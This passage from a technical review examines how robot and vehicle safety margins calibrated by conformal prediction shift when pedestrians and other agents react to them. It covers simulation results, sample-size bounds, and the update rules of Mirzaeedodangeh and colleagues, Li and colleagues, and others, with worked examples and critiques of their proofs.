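Even then, the engineer may not need the settled margin. A frozen margin r keeps the miss rate at or below the permitted level whenever r is at least T(r). On the rising curve above, a car that plans with a margin of 0.7 metres needs only 0.65, so the engineer can install 0.7 and stop recalibrating. A margin of 0.7 metres is also safe for the car that switches maneuvers, because that car then passes behind the pedestrian and needs only 0.4. On a falling curve, the settled margin is worth finding because it is the smallest one that gives the desired coverage.

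The starting margin also matters. In the first crossing, with a weight of 0.4, starting at zero gives margins of 0.48, 0.67 and 0.75 metres, all too small. Starting at 1.6 metres gives 1.12, 0.93 and 0.85, all large enough. Binny and Dixit start at zero, which is acceptable in a simulator but a poor choice for a car among people.

Smoothing also reduces the effect of random variation between batches. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining on finite samples only gets close to the stable model, because each batch gives a slightly different result. If the measured margin in the first crossing has a standard deviation of 0.10 metres from batch to batch, the installed margin keeps varying with a standard deviation of about 0.12 metres under plain repetition and about 0.04 metres with a weight of 0.4.

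### Results in simulation

Binny and Dixit placed simulated vehicles on a circle and sent each to a destination roughly opposite, so that their paths crossed in the middle. In the first scene, one vehicle used calibrated margins and the other ran a similar planner without margins. In the second, all three vehicles used calibrated margins. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

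The experiments compared four approaches. With no calibrated margin, vehicles collided in 43 percent of runs in the first scene and about 35 percent in the second. One-time calibration used 1,000 episodes, while iterative calibration split the same number into four rounds of 250. The fourth approach also retrained the forecaster in every round, on another 250 episodes. The smoothing was light, with a weight of 0.8 or 0.9 on the measured margin.

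| Scene and method | Misses (%) | Collisions (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, 15% misses permitted: one-time calibration | 0.30 | 0.00 | 90.5 |
| Two vehicles: iteration | 12.35 | 0.50 | 96.5 |
| Two vehicles: iteration with retraining | 4.10 | 1.50 | 97.0 |
| Three vehicles, 10% misses permitted: one-time calibration | 40.40 | 2.33 | 88.5 |
| Three vehicles: iteration | 11.03 | 1.00 | 87.5 |
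| Three vehicles: iteration with retraining | 7.10 | 0.00 | 97.0 |

With two vehicles, one-time calibration made the margin far too large, so the vehicle took wide detours and sometimes deadlocked with the other one. Iteration halved its deviation from the direct path, from 0.63 to 0.32, and shortened the average trip from 7.64 to 6.67 seconds. Each method had only 200 runs, so the success rates of 90.5 and 96.5 percent mean 19 and 7 failures. That difference is probably real, but the difference between 96.5 and 97.0 percent is a single run.

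With three vehicles, the error was in the opposite direction, and one-time calibration produced four times as many misses as permitted. A likely reason is that all three vehicles changed their driving at once. After the first calibrated margins were introduced, one vehicle deviated about five times as far from its direct path as before, and the other two deviated between three and four times as far. The forecaster therefore had to predict much wider detours than those in the calibration data.

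Iteration reduced the misses to 11.03 percent, still above the permitted 10 percent. The excess is small enough to be sampling error, but the result does not show that the method met its target. The success rate did not improve until Binny and Dixit also retrained the forecaster. Retraining changes the response curve, because a better forecaster makes smaller errors on the same behavior.

The miss rates for each round show what happened along the way.

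| Round | Two vehicles, iteration (%) | Two vehicles, with retraining (%) | Three vehicles, iteration (%) | Three vehicles, with retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 16.00 | 40.90 | 71.25 |
| 2 | 16.60 | 5.90 | 9.78 | 26.80 |
| 3 | 12.25 | 3.00 | 11.90 | 12.25 |
| 4 | 12.35 | 4.10 | 11.03 | 7.10 |

With two vehicles, the first margin is too large and the second too small, as in the invented crossing. The 16.60 percent miss rate in round 2 is within sampling error of the permitted 15 percent, but collisions rose from none to 13 in 200 runs before falling to one in round 4. With three vehicles, the method with the best final result did worst at first. Its miss rate was above 10 percent for three rounds, and 94 percent of its longest look-ahead forecasts missed in the first round.

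Binny and Dixit kept iterating with three vehicles after the stopping rule was met, and the margins began to change again. They conclude that the fixed point is unstable in this case. The margins oscillated most when new measurements had larger weights, as expected if the response curve falls steeply. With a weight of 0.9, the procedure converges only if the curve's slope is above about −1.2. A stopping rule that compares two successive rounds can therefore end the procedure while the margin is only temporarily moving slowly.

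Binny and Dixit observe that round 2 had the best balance of coverage and success, and that its margins may be close to a fixed point. An engineer who picks a round by its test results needs fresh episodes to confirm the choice, because the best of four noisy results tends to overstate how well that round performs.

The miss rates are also averages over the ten look-ahead steps, each with its own margin and permitted miss rate. The share of episodes with a miss at one or more steps can be considerably higher. Every vehicle in these tests ran the same type of planner, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly margins settle among people.

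### Checking the final margin

As Cherenson and Panagou point out, the theorem establishes that the margins converge under repetition but does not guarantee coverage after each policy update. That coverage requires allowing in advance for how other agents will react. Even where the margins converge, the final margin's coverage needs its own check, because the installed value is a smoothed average of measurements made under several policies.

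Once the engineer freezes the margin, all new episodes come from one policy, and the engineer can check coverage by counting misses. By the exact rule for calibration-conditional coverage, four or fewer misses in 100 new episodes show with 95 percent confidence that coverage is at least 90 percent. A margin exactly at the settled value has a true coverage of 90 percent and would pass this test only about 2 percent of the time, so the engineer should install a somewhat larger one. Where the required margin falls as the installed margin grows, a small increase creates more slack than the amount added. In the first crossing, adding 0.1 metres to the settled margin brings it to 0.9 metres. The pedestrian's calmer behavior then requires only 0.75, which leaves 0.15 to spare.

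If the check fails, setting the margin to the quantile of the new scores would change the policy again, so the engineer would have to repeat the check under the new margin.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), notes that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data that this model produces. Finding the model with the lowest possible loss is much harder, because it requires comparing each model on the data it would produce. The survey also notes that methods which need many samples, such as repeated retraining, seem practical only where samples are easy to collect. Four rounds of 250 episodes take minutes in a simulator, but five weeks in a square where the car makes 200 crossings a week. An engineer with a realistic simulator can run the early rounds in it and only the last ones on the street.

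The theory also assumes that people react to each new policy as if it were the first, and that they settle into their new behavior before the engineer starts recording. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a variant in which behavior depends on past behavior as well as on the current model.

When people adapt slowly, a margin can appear settled before it is. Suppose the car has driven with a margin of 1.2 metres for a year, so people around it move calmly and the required margin is only 0.6 metres, which the engineer installs. If people adjust only 5 percent of the way to their new behavior while the next batch is recorded, the required margin measured from that batch is 0.615 metres, and the procedure stops because the margin has barely changed. Over the following months, people get used to the closer car and swerve more, and the required margin rises toward 0.9 metres. The engineer would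 notice this only by repeating the check later.

### How much data a stable state requires

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, worked out how many samples a procedure needs to guarantee coverage in the stable state that repeated retraining reaches. The number depends on a sensitivity L, which bounds how much the data distribution changes, in total variation distance, when the deployed predictor changes by one unit.

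They prove that if L is 1 or more, no procedure with a finite number of samples can guarantee useful predictions with the desired coverage in every environment of that sensitivity. A useful prediction here rules out at least one possible outcome. For a robot, a useless prediction would be an infinite margin.

The proof uses two environments that look the same but end up in opposite states. Suppose a forecaster at each of two crossings announces the probability that a pedestrian will step out, and people respond to the forecast. The true probability is always higher than the announced one by a small amount e at the first crossing, and lower by e at the second. Each retraining sets the forecast to the observed frequency, and people's response shifts the true probability a little further in the same direction. This continues until almost everyone steps out at the first crossing and almost everyone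 waits at the second. In these stable states, the only useful predictions are "steps out" and "waits", respectively.

Yet for any given forecast, the two probabilities differ by at most 2e. With 1,000 episodes and e = 0.0005, the expected difference is at most one pedestrian in the entire dataset, too little to tell the squares apart reliably. Collecting more episodes does not solve the problem, because for any number of episodes, some pair of squares has an e too small to detect.

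If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but requires more data. Suppose the true probability is a + Lθ in one square and a + g + Lθ in the other, where θ is the announced probability and g is a small gap. The stable probabilities are a/(1 − L) and (a + g)/(1 − L), so the gap grows by a factor of 1/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, a gap of one percentage point at any given forecast becomes ten points in the stable state.

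With n episodes, an engineer can detect only gaps larger than roughly 1/√n, so the unavoidable excess in the miss rate is of order 1/((1 − L)√n). Keeping that excess below a fixed level takes a number of episodes that grows as 1/(1 − L)². This is 4 times as many at L = 0.5 as in an environment that does not react, 11 times as many at 0.7, and 100 times as many at 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro give a procedure that matches this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when the loss function is smooth and well curved. Their more general procedure needs data in proportion to 1/(1 − L)³, or 1,000 times as much at L = 0.9.

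Both procedures retrain for several rounds, freeze the resulting predictor, and then calibrate on fresh data. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if the frozen predictor is within ε of the stable one, coverage in the stable state is at least 1 − α − Lε. This is the earlier bound with a total variation distance of at most Lε. With α = 0.1, L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90 to 88 percent. If the engineer keeps using the frozen predictor, the Lε loss disappears because the calibration data come from the same behavior the predictor will face.

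However, this result does not apply directly to a planner. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's model, people react to the predictor but not to the threshold that the final calibration adds. A robot's margin is such a threshold, and people do react to it. The engineer can therefore use the last batch of episodes to check the installed margin, but any new margin set from that batch would need its own check.

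Mahrous and Di Pietro tested the theory in simulations with 2,000 repetitions per setting. The sample size needed to keep the excess miss rate below two percentage points closely followed the formula 107/(1 − L)² + 97 for L up to 0.7. The formula gives about 200 samples at L = 0 and 525 at L = 0.5. The increase is 2.6-fold rather than fourfold because the 97-sample term does not depend on L.

In a simulation of the two nearly identical environments at L = 1, the procedure failed in every repetition with 5,000 samples or more. It almost always returned a prediction that included both outcomes. In another test, with real credit data and simulated applicants who adapt to the model, coverage after calibration on old data fell well below the 90 percent target as applicants reacted more strongly. Retraining and recalibrating kept coverage near 90 percent but widened the prediction intervals. None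 of the tests involved robots.

### Why L is not the slope of the response curve

For a margin, L and the loop gain are different quantities, so "L below 1" does not mean "loop gain below 1". The two coincide in the proof with the two squares, where the total variation distance is the difference between two probabilities and the retrained forecast equals the observed probability.

The loop gain is measured in metres of required margin per metre of installed margin, so it has no unit. L relates a probability to a distance, so its value depends on the unit of distance. For example, a sensitivity of 0.5 per metre is 0.005 per centimetre. For a planner, the threshold of 1 therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a scale for measuring differences between policies.

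The two can also change independently. In the earlier example with 100 episodes, changing two of them shifts the distribution by only 0.02 in total variation but changes the required margin by a metre. If a wider margin sends pedestrians along an entirely different route on which the forecaster errs just as much, the total variation distance between trajectories can be close to 1 while the response curve stays flat. Even in Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulations with normally distributed outcomes, L is the slope of the average outcome against the prediction, and the total variation distance grows only about 0.4 times as fast as that average.

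L also doesn't capture the direction of the reaction. The proof relies on people who reinforce every change, which means a rising response curve. A pedestrian who swerves less when the car keeps its distance has the opposite effect. If the engineer misjudges the level of the curve by 0.1 metres, the settled margin shifts by 0.1/(1 − s), where s is the slope. The shift is 1 metre at a slope of +0.9, but less than 7 centimetres at the first crossing's slope of −0.5.

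Finally, the impossibility is a worst-case result. Every procedure fails in some environment with L of 1 or more, though not necessarily in all of them. In a particular square, an engineer can still freeze a margin and count misses, whatever L is. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L in a pilot deployment and, if it is 1 or more, limiting how strongly predictions influence decisions instead of collecting more data. For a planner, it is more useful to measure T(r) at two or three margins and look at its slope.

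### Lowering the margin without exceeding the permitted miss rate

Recalibration can also start from a margin that is certainly large enough and reduce it in small steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, developed such a method for decision thresholds in general, such as the threshold above which a bank refers a loan application to a human. It starts at a setting with no loss at all. In each round, it records new data under the current setting and moves to the least cautious setting for which

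measured loss + sampling allowance + τ × (size of the step) ≤ permitted loss.

For a planner, the loss can be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The permitted loss is then the permitted miss rate α, and the measured loss is the share of recorded scores above the proposed smaller margin. The sampling allowance covers an unlucky batch, and τ covers people's reactions. The value of τ must be at least the largest change in average loss that a one-unit change in the setting can cause through people's behavior.

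Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true loss stays within the permitted level in every round. They also prove that the final setting is not needlessly cautious, because its loss is within a chosen distance of the permitted level. Neither guarantee requires a loop gain below 1. In the first crossing, such a procedure would approach 0.8 metres from above, without setting the margin to 0.6 metres on the way.

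Mahrous and Di Pietro object that controlling an average loss does not in general give coverage. That is true for many losses, but when the loss records a miss, its average is the miss rate, so controlling it controls coverage. Li and colleagues explicitly allow prediction sets. Their main theorem assumes a loss that changes continuously with the setting, and a miss is all or nothing, but they state that the theory extends easily to losses with limited jumps.

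The protection requires many episodes when the permitted miss rate is low. Suppose the engineer permits 10 percent misses, wants to search a range of two metres in at most 20 rounds with δ = 0.1, and sets τ to 0.2 per metre. With 2,000 episodes per round and Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest of the bounds that Li and colleagues discuss, the sampling allowance is 3.9 percentage points. The method then keeps misses below 10 percent but does not guarantee that the final margin is useful. With 10,000 episodes per round, it guarantees a final miss rate between about 2.5 and 10 percent, but may need up to 200,000 episodes in total. Sharper bounds reduce these numbers, but the method is still better suited to simulation than to real streets.

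Li and colleagues tested the method on credit data with simulated applicants who adjust their applications to the threshold. They permitted a loss of 0.3, three times the miss rate in the example above, and used 2,000 cases per round. The loss stayed at 0.3 or below when τ was at least the measured sensitivity, which was at most 1.38. Some smaller values of τ, including 0.5, also kept the loss within this limit because the simulated applicants reacted less harmfully than the theory allows. Larger values of τ led to smaller steps and more rounds.

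The engineer has to choose τ before knowing how people react to the smaller margins. Li and colleagues suggest estimating its likely range from knowledge of the application and choosing a value high enough to be safe. If people react more strongly than the chosen value allows, the guarantee no longer applies. A cautious starting margin that covers every conceivable forecast error may also leave the planner no path through a narrow street.

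## Carrying a safety guarantee across a change of planner

Recalibration measures the margin that fits the policy the robot has just followed, but the planner that uses this margin will follow a different policy. Before the robot drives with the margin, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add to it an upper limit on how much the change of policy can increase the forecast errors. They published the method in June 2026 at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference, about seven months after the first version.

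The procedure has four steps.

1. Start with a margin that is certainly large enough, for example one that covers the forecast errors under any policy the robot could follow.
2. Freeze the policy, record a batch of episodes, and compute the measured margin q with the calibration-conditional rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, q gives a coverage of at least 1 − α under the frozen policy.
3. Find the smallest new margin that leaves room for q plus the allowance.
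4. Compute the plan for the new margin. If the planner finds one, deploy it and return to step 2.

### How far a change of plan can move other agents

Suppose a pedestrian has the same intentions in two episodes, but the car follows policy π in one and π′ in the other. The method assumes that the pedestrian's positions in the two episodes are never further apart than

β_T ‖π′ − π‖,

where ‖π′ − π‖ is the largest difference between the two policies' commands at any time step. The subscript T stands for the number of time steps in an episode and has nothing to do with the response curve T(r).

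Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive β_T by following the difference between the two episodes step by step. Let a be the largest factor by which a difference in the car's position can grow in one step, and b the largest displacement that one unit of changed command adds. Both cars start in the same place, so they can drift apart by at most

A = b(1 + a + a² + …)

per unit of changed command, with one term for each time step. The pedestrian's difference grows in the same way. In one step it can grow by a factor g, and it gains at most h for each metre between the two cars and m for each unit of changed command. The result is

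β_T = (hA + m)(1 + g + g² + …).

An episode's score is its largest forecast error. If the change of policy displaces the pedestrian by at most M at every moment, then by the triangle inequality the score increases by at most M. Every episode that would have scored at most q under the old policy therefore scores at most q + M under the new one, so a margin of q + M covers at least a share 1 − α of the new episodes. This reasoning comes from adversarially robust conformal prediction, which Gendler, Weng, Daniel and Romano introduced in 2022 for data that may change by a bounded amount. Here the change comes from the new policy instead of an adversary.

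The proof covers only robots whose policy is a sequence of commands that the planner fixes before the episode, and whose forecast is a single fixed path. The robot described at the start replans at every step and also responds to the pedestrian, so its commands differ between episodes under the same policy. For that robot, β_T would have to bound the whole interaction between robot and pedestrian.

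### The update rule and its two branches

The new margin must satisfy

r_next ≥ q + β_T ‖π(r_next) − π(r)‖.

The unknown margin appears on both sides of the condition, because the allowance depends on the new policy, which depends on the margin. One way to solve this is to search numerically for the smallest margin that satisfies the condition, solving the planning problem for each candidate.

A second assumption replaces the search with a formula. Let L_U be an upper limit on how much the planner's commands change per metre of margin. The allowance is then at most κ|r_next − r|, where κ = β_T L_U is an upper bound on the loop gain, and it is enough that

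r_next ≥ q + κ|r_next − r|.

If q is at most r, the margin can shrink. The absolute value equals r − r_next, and the condition becomes (1 + κ) r_next ≥ q + κr. The smallest solution is

r_next = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

If q is greater than r, the margin has to grow. The absolute value equals r_next − r, the condition becomes (1 − κ) r_next ≥ q − κr, and the smallest solution is

r_next = (q − κr) / (1 − κ).

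The formula for shrinking the margin is the smoothing that Binny and Dixit use, with a weight of 1/(1 + κ) on the measured margin, so the weight is smaller when the possible reaction is stronger. By contrast, the formula for growing the margin raises it by (q − r)/(1 − κ), which is more than the measured shortfall, because the larger margin changes behavior again and may require more room.

The closed form requires κ below 1 because the margin may have to grow. At κ = 1, each extra metre of margin requires another metre of allowance, so the margin is never large enough. The formula for shrinking the margin holds at any κ, although the steps become very small.

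### Two worked examples

In the drone study by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the first margin was 8 metres, the measured margin about 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6. The update gives

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres.

The margin shrinks by 4.18 metres, so the allowance is 0.6 × 4.18 = 2.51 metres, which together with the measured 1.31 makes 3.82.

Suppose the engineer starts at 2 metres in the invented crossing with T(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r, also uses κ = 0.6, and measures T(r) without sampling error.

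| Margin in use (m) | Measured margin q (m) | Allowance (m) | New margin (m) | Margin that the new behavior requires (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.000 | 0.200 | 0.675 | 0.875 | 0.763 |
| 0.875 | 0.763 | 0.042 | 0.805 | 0.798 |
| 0.805 | 0.798 | 0.003 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Each new margin is at least as large as the pedestrian's new behavior requires. From the same starting point, plain recalibration would set the margin to 0.2 metres, and the car would then come so close to the pedestrian that it needed a margin of 1.1 metres.

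The protection depends on κ being large enough. With κ = 0.3, the first update gives a margin of (0.2 + 0.6)/1.3 = 0.615 metres, but the new behavior requires 0.892 metres. An engineer who underestimates the reaction therefore installs too small a margin while believing the margin is guaranteed.

The rule can also correct a starting margin that is too small. With a starting margin of 0.6 metres, the car needs 0.9, so the rule sets the next margin to (0.9 − 0.36)/0.4 = 1.35 metres. This is more than necessary, and the following update lowers it to 0.83. A safe starting margin protects the first batch of episodes, but the later updates do not depend on it.

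### The car and the pedestrian

In the car and pedestrian simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the pedestrian walks at 0.5 metres per second. The forecaster ignores the push away from the car, which is 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre and 0.2 metres per second at 2 metres. Each episode lasts five seconds, and each update uses 1,000 episodes with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

With the allowance, the margin fell from a large starting value to about 0.78, and coverage stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. The planner's cost fell along with the margin, as expected, because any plan permitted under a larger margin is also permitted under a smaller one.

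Under plain recalibration, coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the margin had stabilized. The car initially gave the pedestrian a wide berth, so the pedestrian hardly reacted and the measured margin was small. With that small margin, the car came closer, and the pedestrian moved away further than the margin allowed. Coverage probably fell so far because the pedestrians differ very little. Their random motion adds up to a standard deviation of only about 0.11 metres in each direction over an episode, so a margin that is slightly too small for one is too small for nearly all.

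Many of these misses were probably harmless, because this pedestrian always moves away from the car. The same loss of coverage would be more dangerous in a simulation where people sometimes step toward the car.

At episode 3, the numerical search unexpectedly gave a slightly larger margin than the closed form, about 0.80 compared with 0.78. The closed form replaces the actual change of plan with an upper limit, so from the same starting point it should give the larger margin. The gap is small enough to be sampling error, but it could also mean the value used for L_U was too low.

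### The drones

In the second study, one drone flew among five others that had learned to navigate with a penalty for collisions. Each update used 200 episodes, and another 100 tested the result. The margin fell from 8 metres to 3.82 and reached about 1.02 by episode 5. The drone's reward for progress toward its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, and coverage stayed above 90 percent.

However, every rule in the comparison avoided collisions in all test runs, including plain recalibration and a fixed margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had trained among equally cautious ones and hardly changed their behavior when the margin changed. The study therefore shows that the method can reduce a very cautious margin without losing coverage, but not that the allowance was necessary. The 100 test runs per episode are also too few to rule out a collision rate of up to 3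 percent.

The new method earned more reward than plain recalibration, which the paper attributes to a smaller final margin. But both rules stop changing the margin only when q = r, and only one margin satisfies this if the loop gain is below 1. A difference in their final margins would therefore mean that plain recalibration had not yet settled or that the loop gain was not below 1.

The study also has a gap in how it handles five agents at once. It computes a separate margin for each of the other drones and uses the largest, which the paper says makes safety hold for all of them simultaneously. But 90 percent coverage for each of five drones guarantees only 50 percent for all five together, because the misses may occur in different episodes. Scoring each episode by its largest error across all the drones would fix this without more data.

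### Does the method converge when κ is above one third?

The convergence theorem in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues requires κ below 1/3, but the drones used 0.6. In the proof, the threshold comes from the growing branch, where each update multiplies the distance to the settled margin by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). This bound is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3, and at κ = 0.6 it is 3.

For the shrinking branch, the proof gives a smaller factor, 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 whenever κ is. The theorem then applies the worse of the two factors to every update. This is stricter than necessary if measurements are exact and κ really bounds the slope of the response curve. A margin above the settled value r* then always shrinks, and it cannot fall below r*, because

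q + κr ≥ r* − κ(r − r*) + κr = (1 + κ) r*.

A margin below r* grows once, to r* or higher, and shrinks from then on. With exact measurements, the procedure therefore converges for every κ below 1. At κ = 0.6, each shrinking step removes at least a quarter of the remaining distance, which agrees with the steady decrease in the drone study.

Sampling error causes more trouble when κ is large. If an unlucky batch gives a q that is 0.04 metres above the current margin, the growing branch raises the margin by 0.1 metres at κ = 0.6 and by 0.4 metres at κ = 0.9. The margin then keeps jumping up and sinking back, which reduces speed but not safety.

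### Where κ comes from

The formula for β_T can give very large values over long episodes because g compounds at every time step. In the simulation of a car and a pedestrian, as long as the two stay at least 0.8 metres apart, the study's safe distance, the push changes by up to 0.76 metres per second for each metre of displacement. With steps of a tenth of a second, h is at least 0.076 and g at least 1.076. The car can drift by A = 5 metres for each metre per second of changed command. Over 50 steps, β_T comes to about 190 metres.

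The pedestrian cannot move nearly that far. At those distances the push is at most 0.61 metres per second, so after five seconds two versions of the same walk are at most about 6 metres apart. If an extra metre of margin shifts the car's path by a metre, the commands must change by at least 0.2 metres per second. κ is then at least 38, and the closed form is useless in the growing direction.

The formula does not give a finite number at distances close to zero, because the direction of the push flips when the pedestrian passes from one side of the car to the other.

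Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be too conservative even for moderately long episodes, and suggest estimating the constants from data. The engineer runs the planner with several margins and takes the steepest slope between any two results. This estimate is an upper bound with probability 1 − δ_β, under additional assumptions about how densely the data cover the range. The confidence in each update then falls from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − δ_β, for example from 95 to 90 percent.

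The engineer can often work with a smaller constant than the proof uses. The proof limits how far the score of every single episode can move, but coverage only requires that the new margin be at least T(r_next). A limit on the slope of the response curve is enough for that:

T(r_next) ≤ T(r) + κ|r_next − r| ≤ q + κ|r_next − r| ≤ r_next.

The middle step holds whenever q is at least T(r), which the calibration ensures with probability at least 1 − δ. Any κ of at least 0.5 is therefore enough for the first crossing, whatever individual pedestrians do.

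But slopes measured at large margins may be a poor guide to slopes at small ones. In the earlier example of a car that switches maneuvers, the car passes in front of the pedestrian when its margin is below 0.7 metres and behind otherwise. Passing behind requires a margin of 0.4 metres, and passing in front requires 1.0. An engineer who measures at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 metres therefore finds a flat curve. Even with a cautious κ of 0.3, an update from 1.2 metres gives (0.4 + 0.36)/1.3 = 0.58 metres. The car then passes in front with a margin far below the 1.0 metres required.

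Finding this jump in advance requires driving with the small margins whose safety is in question. This can be done in a simulator, but then the guarantee on the street depends on the simulated pedestrians reacting at least as strongly as real ones. Limiting the size of each update would help, because an engineer who reduces the margin from 1.2 to 1.1 metres needs to know the slope only between those two values.

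### What the sample size costs

The simple correction for an unlucky calibration sample is much larger with the drone study's 200 episodes than with the pedestrian study's 1,000. The table gives the values for δ = 0.05.

| Episodes per update | Correction | Miss rate used for calibration, α = 0.1 | Score that becomes q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0387 | 0.0613 | 939th smallest |
| 200 | 0.0865 | 0.0135 | 198th smallest |

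In the drone study, the measured margin was thus the third-largest of 200 errors. That margin covers about 98.5 percent of new episodes on average, so the method's target is well above 90 percent even before it adds any allowance, and it settles at a larger margin than r*. The exact binomial rule gives the same confidence using the 188th-smallest error, which makes it the better choice for an engineer with few episodes.

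Repeated updates also weaken the guarantee, because each one has its own 5 percent chance of relying on an unlucky batch. For twenty updates, the union bound adds these chances to get 20 × 0.05 = 1, which gives no joint guarantee. Since every batch consists of new episodes, the engineer can get a slightly better bound by multiplying each batch's chance of being good. The probability that all twenty are good is then at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, which is still too low for most safety cases.

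With δ = 0.0025 for each of the twenty updates, the sum is 0.05, so all twenty margins have the promised coverage with probability at least 95 percent. The simple correction then requires at least 300 episodes per update, and even with 1,000 it lowers the miss rate used for calibration to 0.045. The exact rule needs only 57 episodes, but the margin is then the largest error in the batch.

If a process has no planned end, a constant δ eventually uses up any budget, so the engineer has to lower δ from one update to the next or stop updating. Once the margin has nearly settled, the engineer loses very little by stopping, and a frozen margin does not need a new guarantee until conditions change.

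### Errors in the robot's own model

The same circular dependence can arise without other agents. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies the update rule to robots with an imperfect model of their own motion. The margin covers the difference between the modeled and actual motion. Changing the margin changes the controller, which takes the robot through different states, where the model may be less accurate.

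The controllers use two standard tools. A control barrier function is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the controller chooses commands that keep the function's value from falling too fast as the robot approaches the edge. A control Lyapunov function measures how far the robot is from a target state, and the controller makes it decrease steadily. The margin makes both conditions stricter to allow for the model's error.

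An example in the paper shows how badly a single calibration can fail. The robot's position x must stay at or above zero. In the model, a positive command increases x, but in reality it decreases x. During calibration the command is always −0.3, which moves the robot away from the edge and keeps it safe in every run. Calibration at α = 0.1 gives a margin of about 1.34. To satisfy the stricter condition, the controller then issues large positive commands, and every run leaves the safe region.

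The update rule would not help this robot. The model's error is (2 + x) times the size of the command, so over the relevant range each extra unit of margin adds at least two units of error. The loop gain is therefore at least 2, and no margin is large enough. Checking whether the error grows faster than the margin would reveal the problem, but fixing it requires a better model.

The method did better in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, where κ was 0.3. The margin fell from about 2.75 to 2.38 within roughly two updates. Against a target of 90 percent, coverage was 99.8 percent with the allowance, 87.2 percent with plain recalibration and 66.8 percent with a single calibration. None of these methods led to a collision. In a second test, balancing a pendulum, a single calibration was enough, and only the controller without any margin failed.

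The proof in this paper also closes a small gap. The earlier paper states its lemma for a fixed allowance, but the allowance depends on the new margin, which depends on the calibration data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove the lemma for an allowance that may depend on the data.

### Teams of robots

Cherenson and Panagou extended the method to teams, where κ is easier to find because the engineer often knows the software of all the agents. Each class of robot, such as ground vehicles or drones, has its own margin. Changing one class's margin can affect the errors of every other class, so the method updates all margins together.

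The unit of calibration is the whole mission, or episode. The designer decides how many robots in each class may exceed their margin. If one of five may, the mission's score for that class is the fourth-smallest of the five robots' scores. Three hundred missions then give 300 calibration scores per class, however many robots take part.

A 90 percent guarantee for the mission is weaker for any particular robot. If one of five robots may exceed the margin, a robot picked at random stays within it with probability at least 0.9 × 4/5 = 72 percent. A designer who needs a higher bound has to permit fewer exceptions.

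For six drones that carry a load together, Cherenson and Panagou derived κ from the control software and known limits on the disturbances, obtaining 0.106 for the lighter drones and 0.324 for the heavier ones. In pairs of simulated missions that differed only in their margins, no change in the scores exceeded these bounds. After five updates, the margin had fallen from 1.5 newtons to 0.159 for the lighter drones, with 99.9 percent coverage, and to 1.481 for the heavier ones, with 96.1 percent coverage. Compared with using no margin, the method reduced the average largest position error from 10.5 to 7.7 centimetres but slightly increased the typical error.

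In the other two studies, the paper sets κ without deriving it. It uses values of 9.4 and 10.3 for vehicles that keep a formation while avoiding obstacles. With a single class and κ = 10.3, a shrinking step would cover only 1/11.3 (about 9 percent) of the distance to the measured margin. If the measured margin were larger than the one in use, no larger margin would satisfy the condition. The method then returns to its initial cautious margin, so that margin must remain valid throughout the process.

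Despite the large constants, the formation study gives the best evidence that the allowance matters. Without it, coverage fell below 90 percent after the first update and more robots collided with obstacles. A variant that calibrated each robot separately, ignoring changes in the others' margins, no longer reached the target coverage for the drones after the fifth update. With the allowance, coverage stayed above 90 percent for both classes of robot. But these agents all follow known programs, so the results do not show whether anyone could choose a suitable κ for pedestrians.

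### Using a safe policy's data to limit a new one

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a safe policy that chooses its actions partly at random. They limit how much more often a new policy may choose any action than the safe one did, and use data from the safe policy to set that limit. This avoids estimating a reaction constant.

For example, suppose a robot passes close to people in 5 percent of episodes and keeps a wide berth in the rest. The miss rate is 30 percent in the close passes and 2 percent in the others. If a new policy would pass close in 20 percent of episodes, the engineer can estimate its miss rate by giving the recorded close passes four times their weight and reducing the weight of the others accordingly. The estimate is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6 percent. If the permitted miss rate is 10 percent, the share of close passes could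 rise to about 28 percent, before any allowance for sampling error.

Prinster and colleagues begin with the most cautious limit and relax it only as long as every limit up to that point keeps the risk within the permitted level, with a correction for finite data. Picking the boldest policy that looks safe would favor policies whose risk the data happen to underestimate. The robot enforces the limit by sampling actions and rejecting some. The guarantee holds for finite samples but requires a stable calibration procedure, one whose result changes only slightly when a single data point is replaced.

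The data already contain people's immediate reactions to each action, so the method needs no β_T. But it assumes a stationary environment, in which a close pass provokes the same response however common close passes are. This assumption would fail if people learned to expect them. A planner with a fixed margin is also unsuitable as the safe policy, because it always chooses the same plan in the same situation and provides no data on others. The experiments cover medical questions, active learning and the design of biological molecules, so how well the method works for robots is still unknown.

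### Margins that cover every distribution within a distance

The engineer can instead choose a distance and compute a margin that is valid for every distribution of scores within that distance of the calibration data. Suppose a change of conditions can move each score by at most ε metres, except in a share ρ of episodes, where the score can change by any amount. The margin is the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the calibration scores, plus ε. With α = 0.1, ρ = 0.03 and ε = 0.1 metres, the engineer takes the 93 percent quantile and adds 0.1 metres. If ρ is α or more, no finite margin is guaranteed to be enough.

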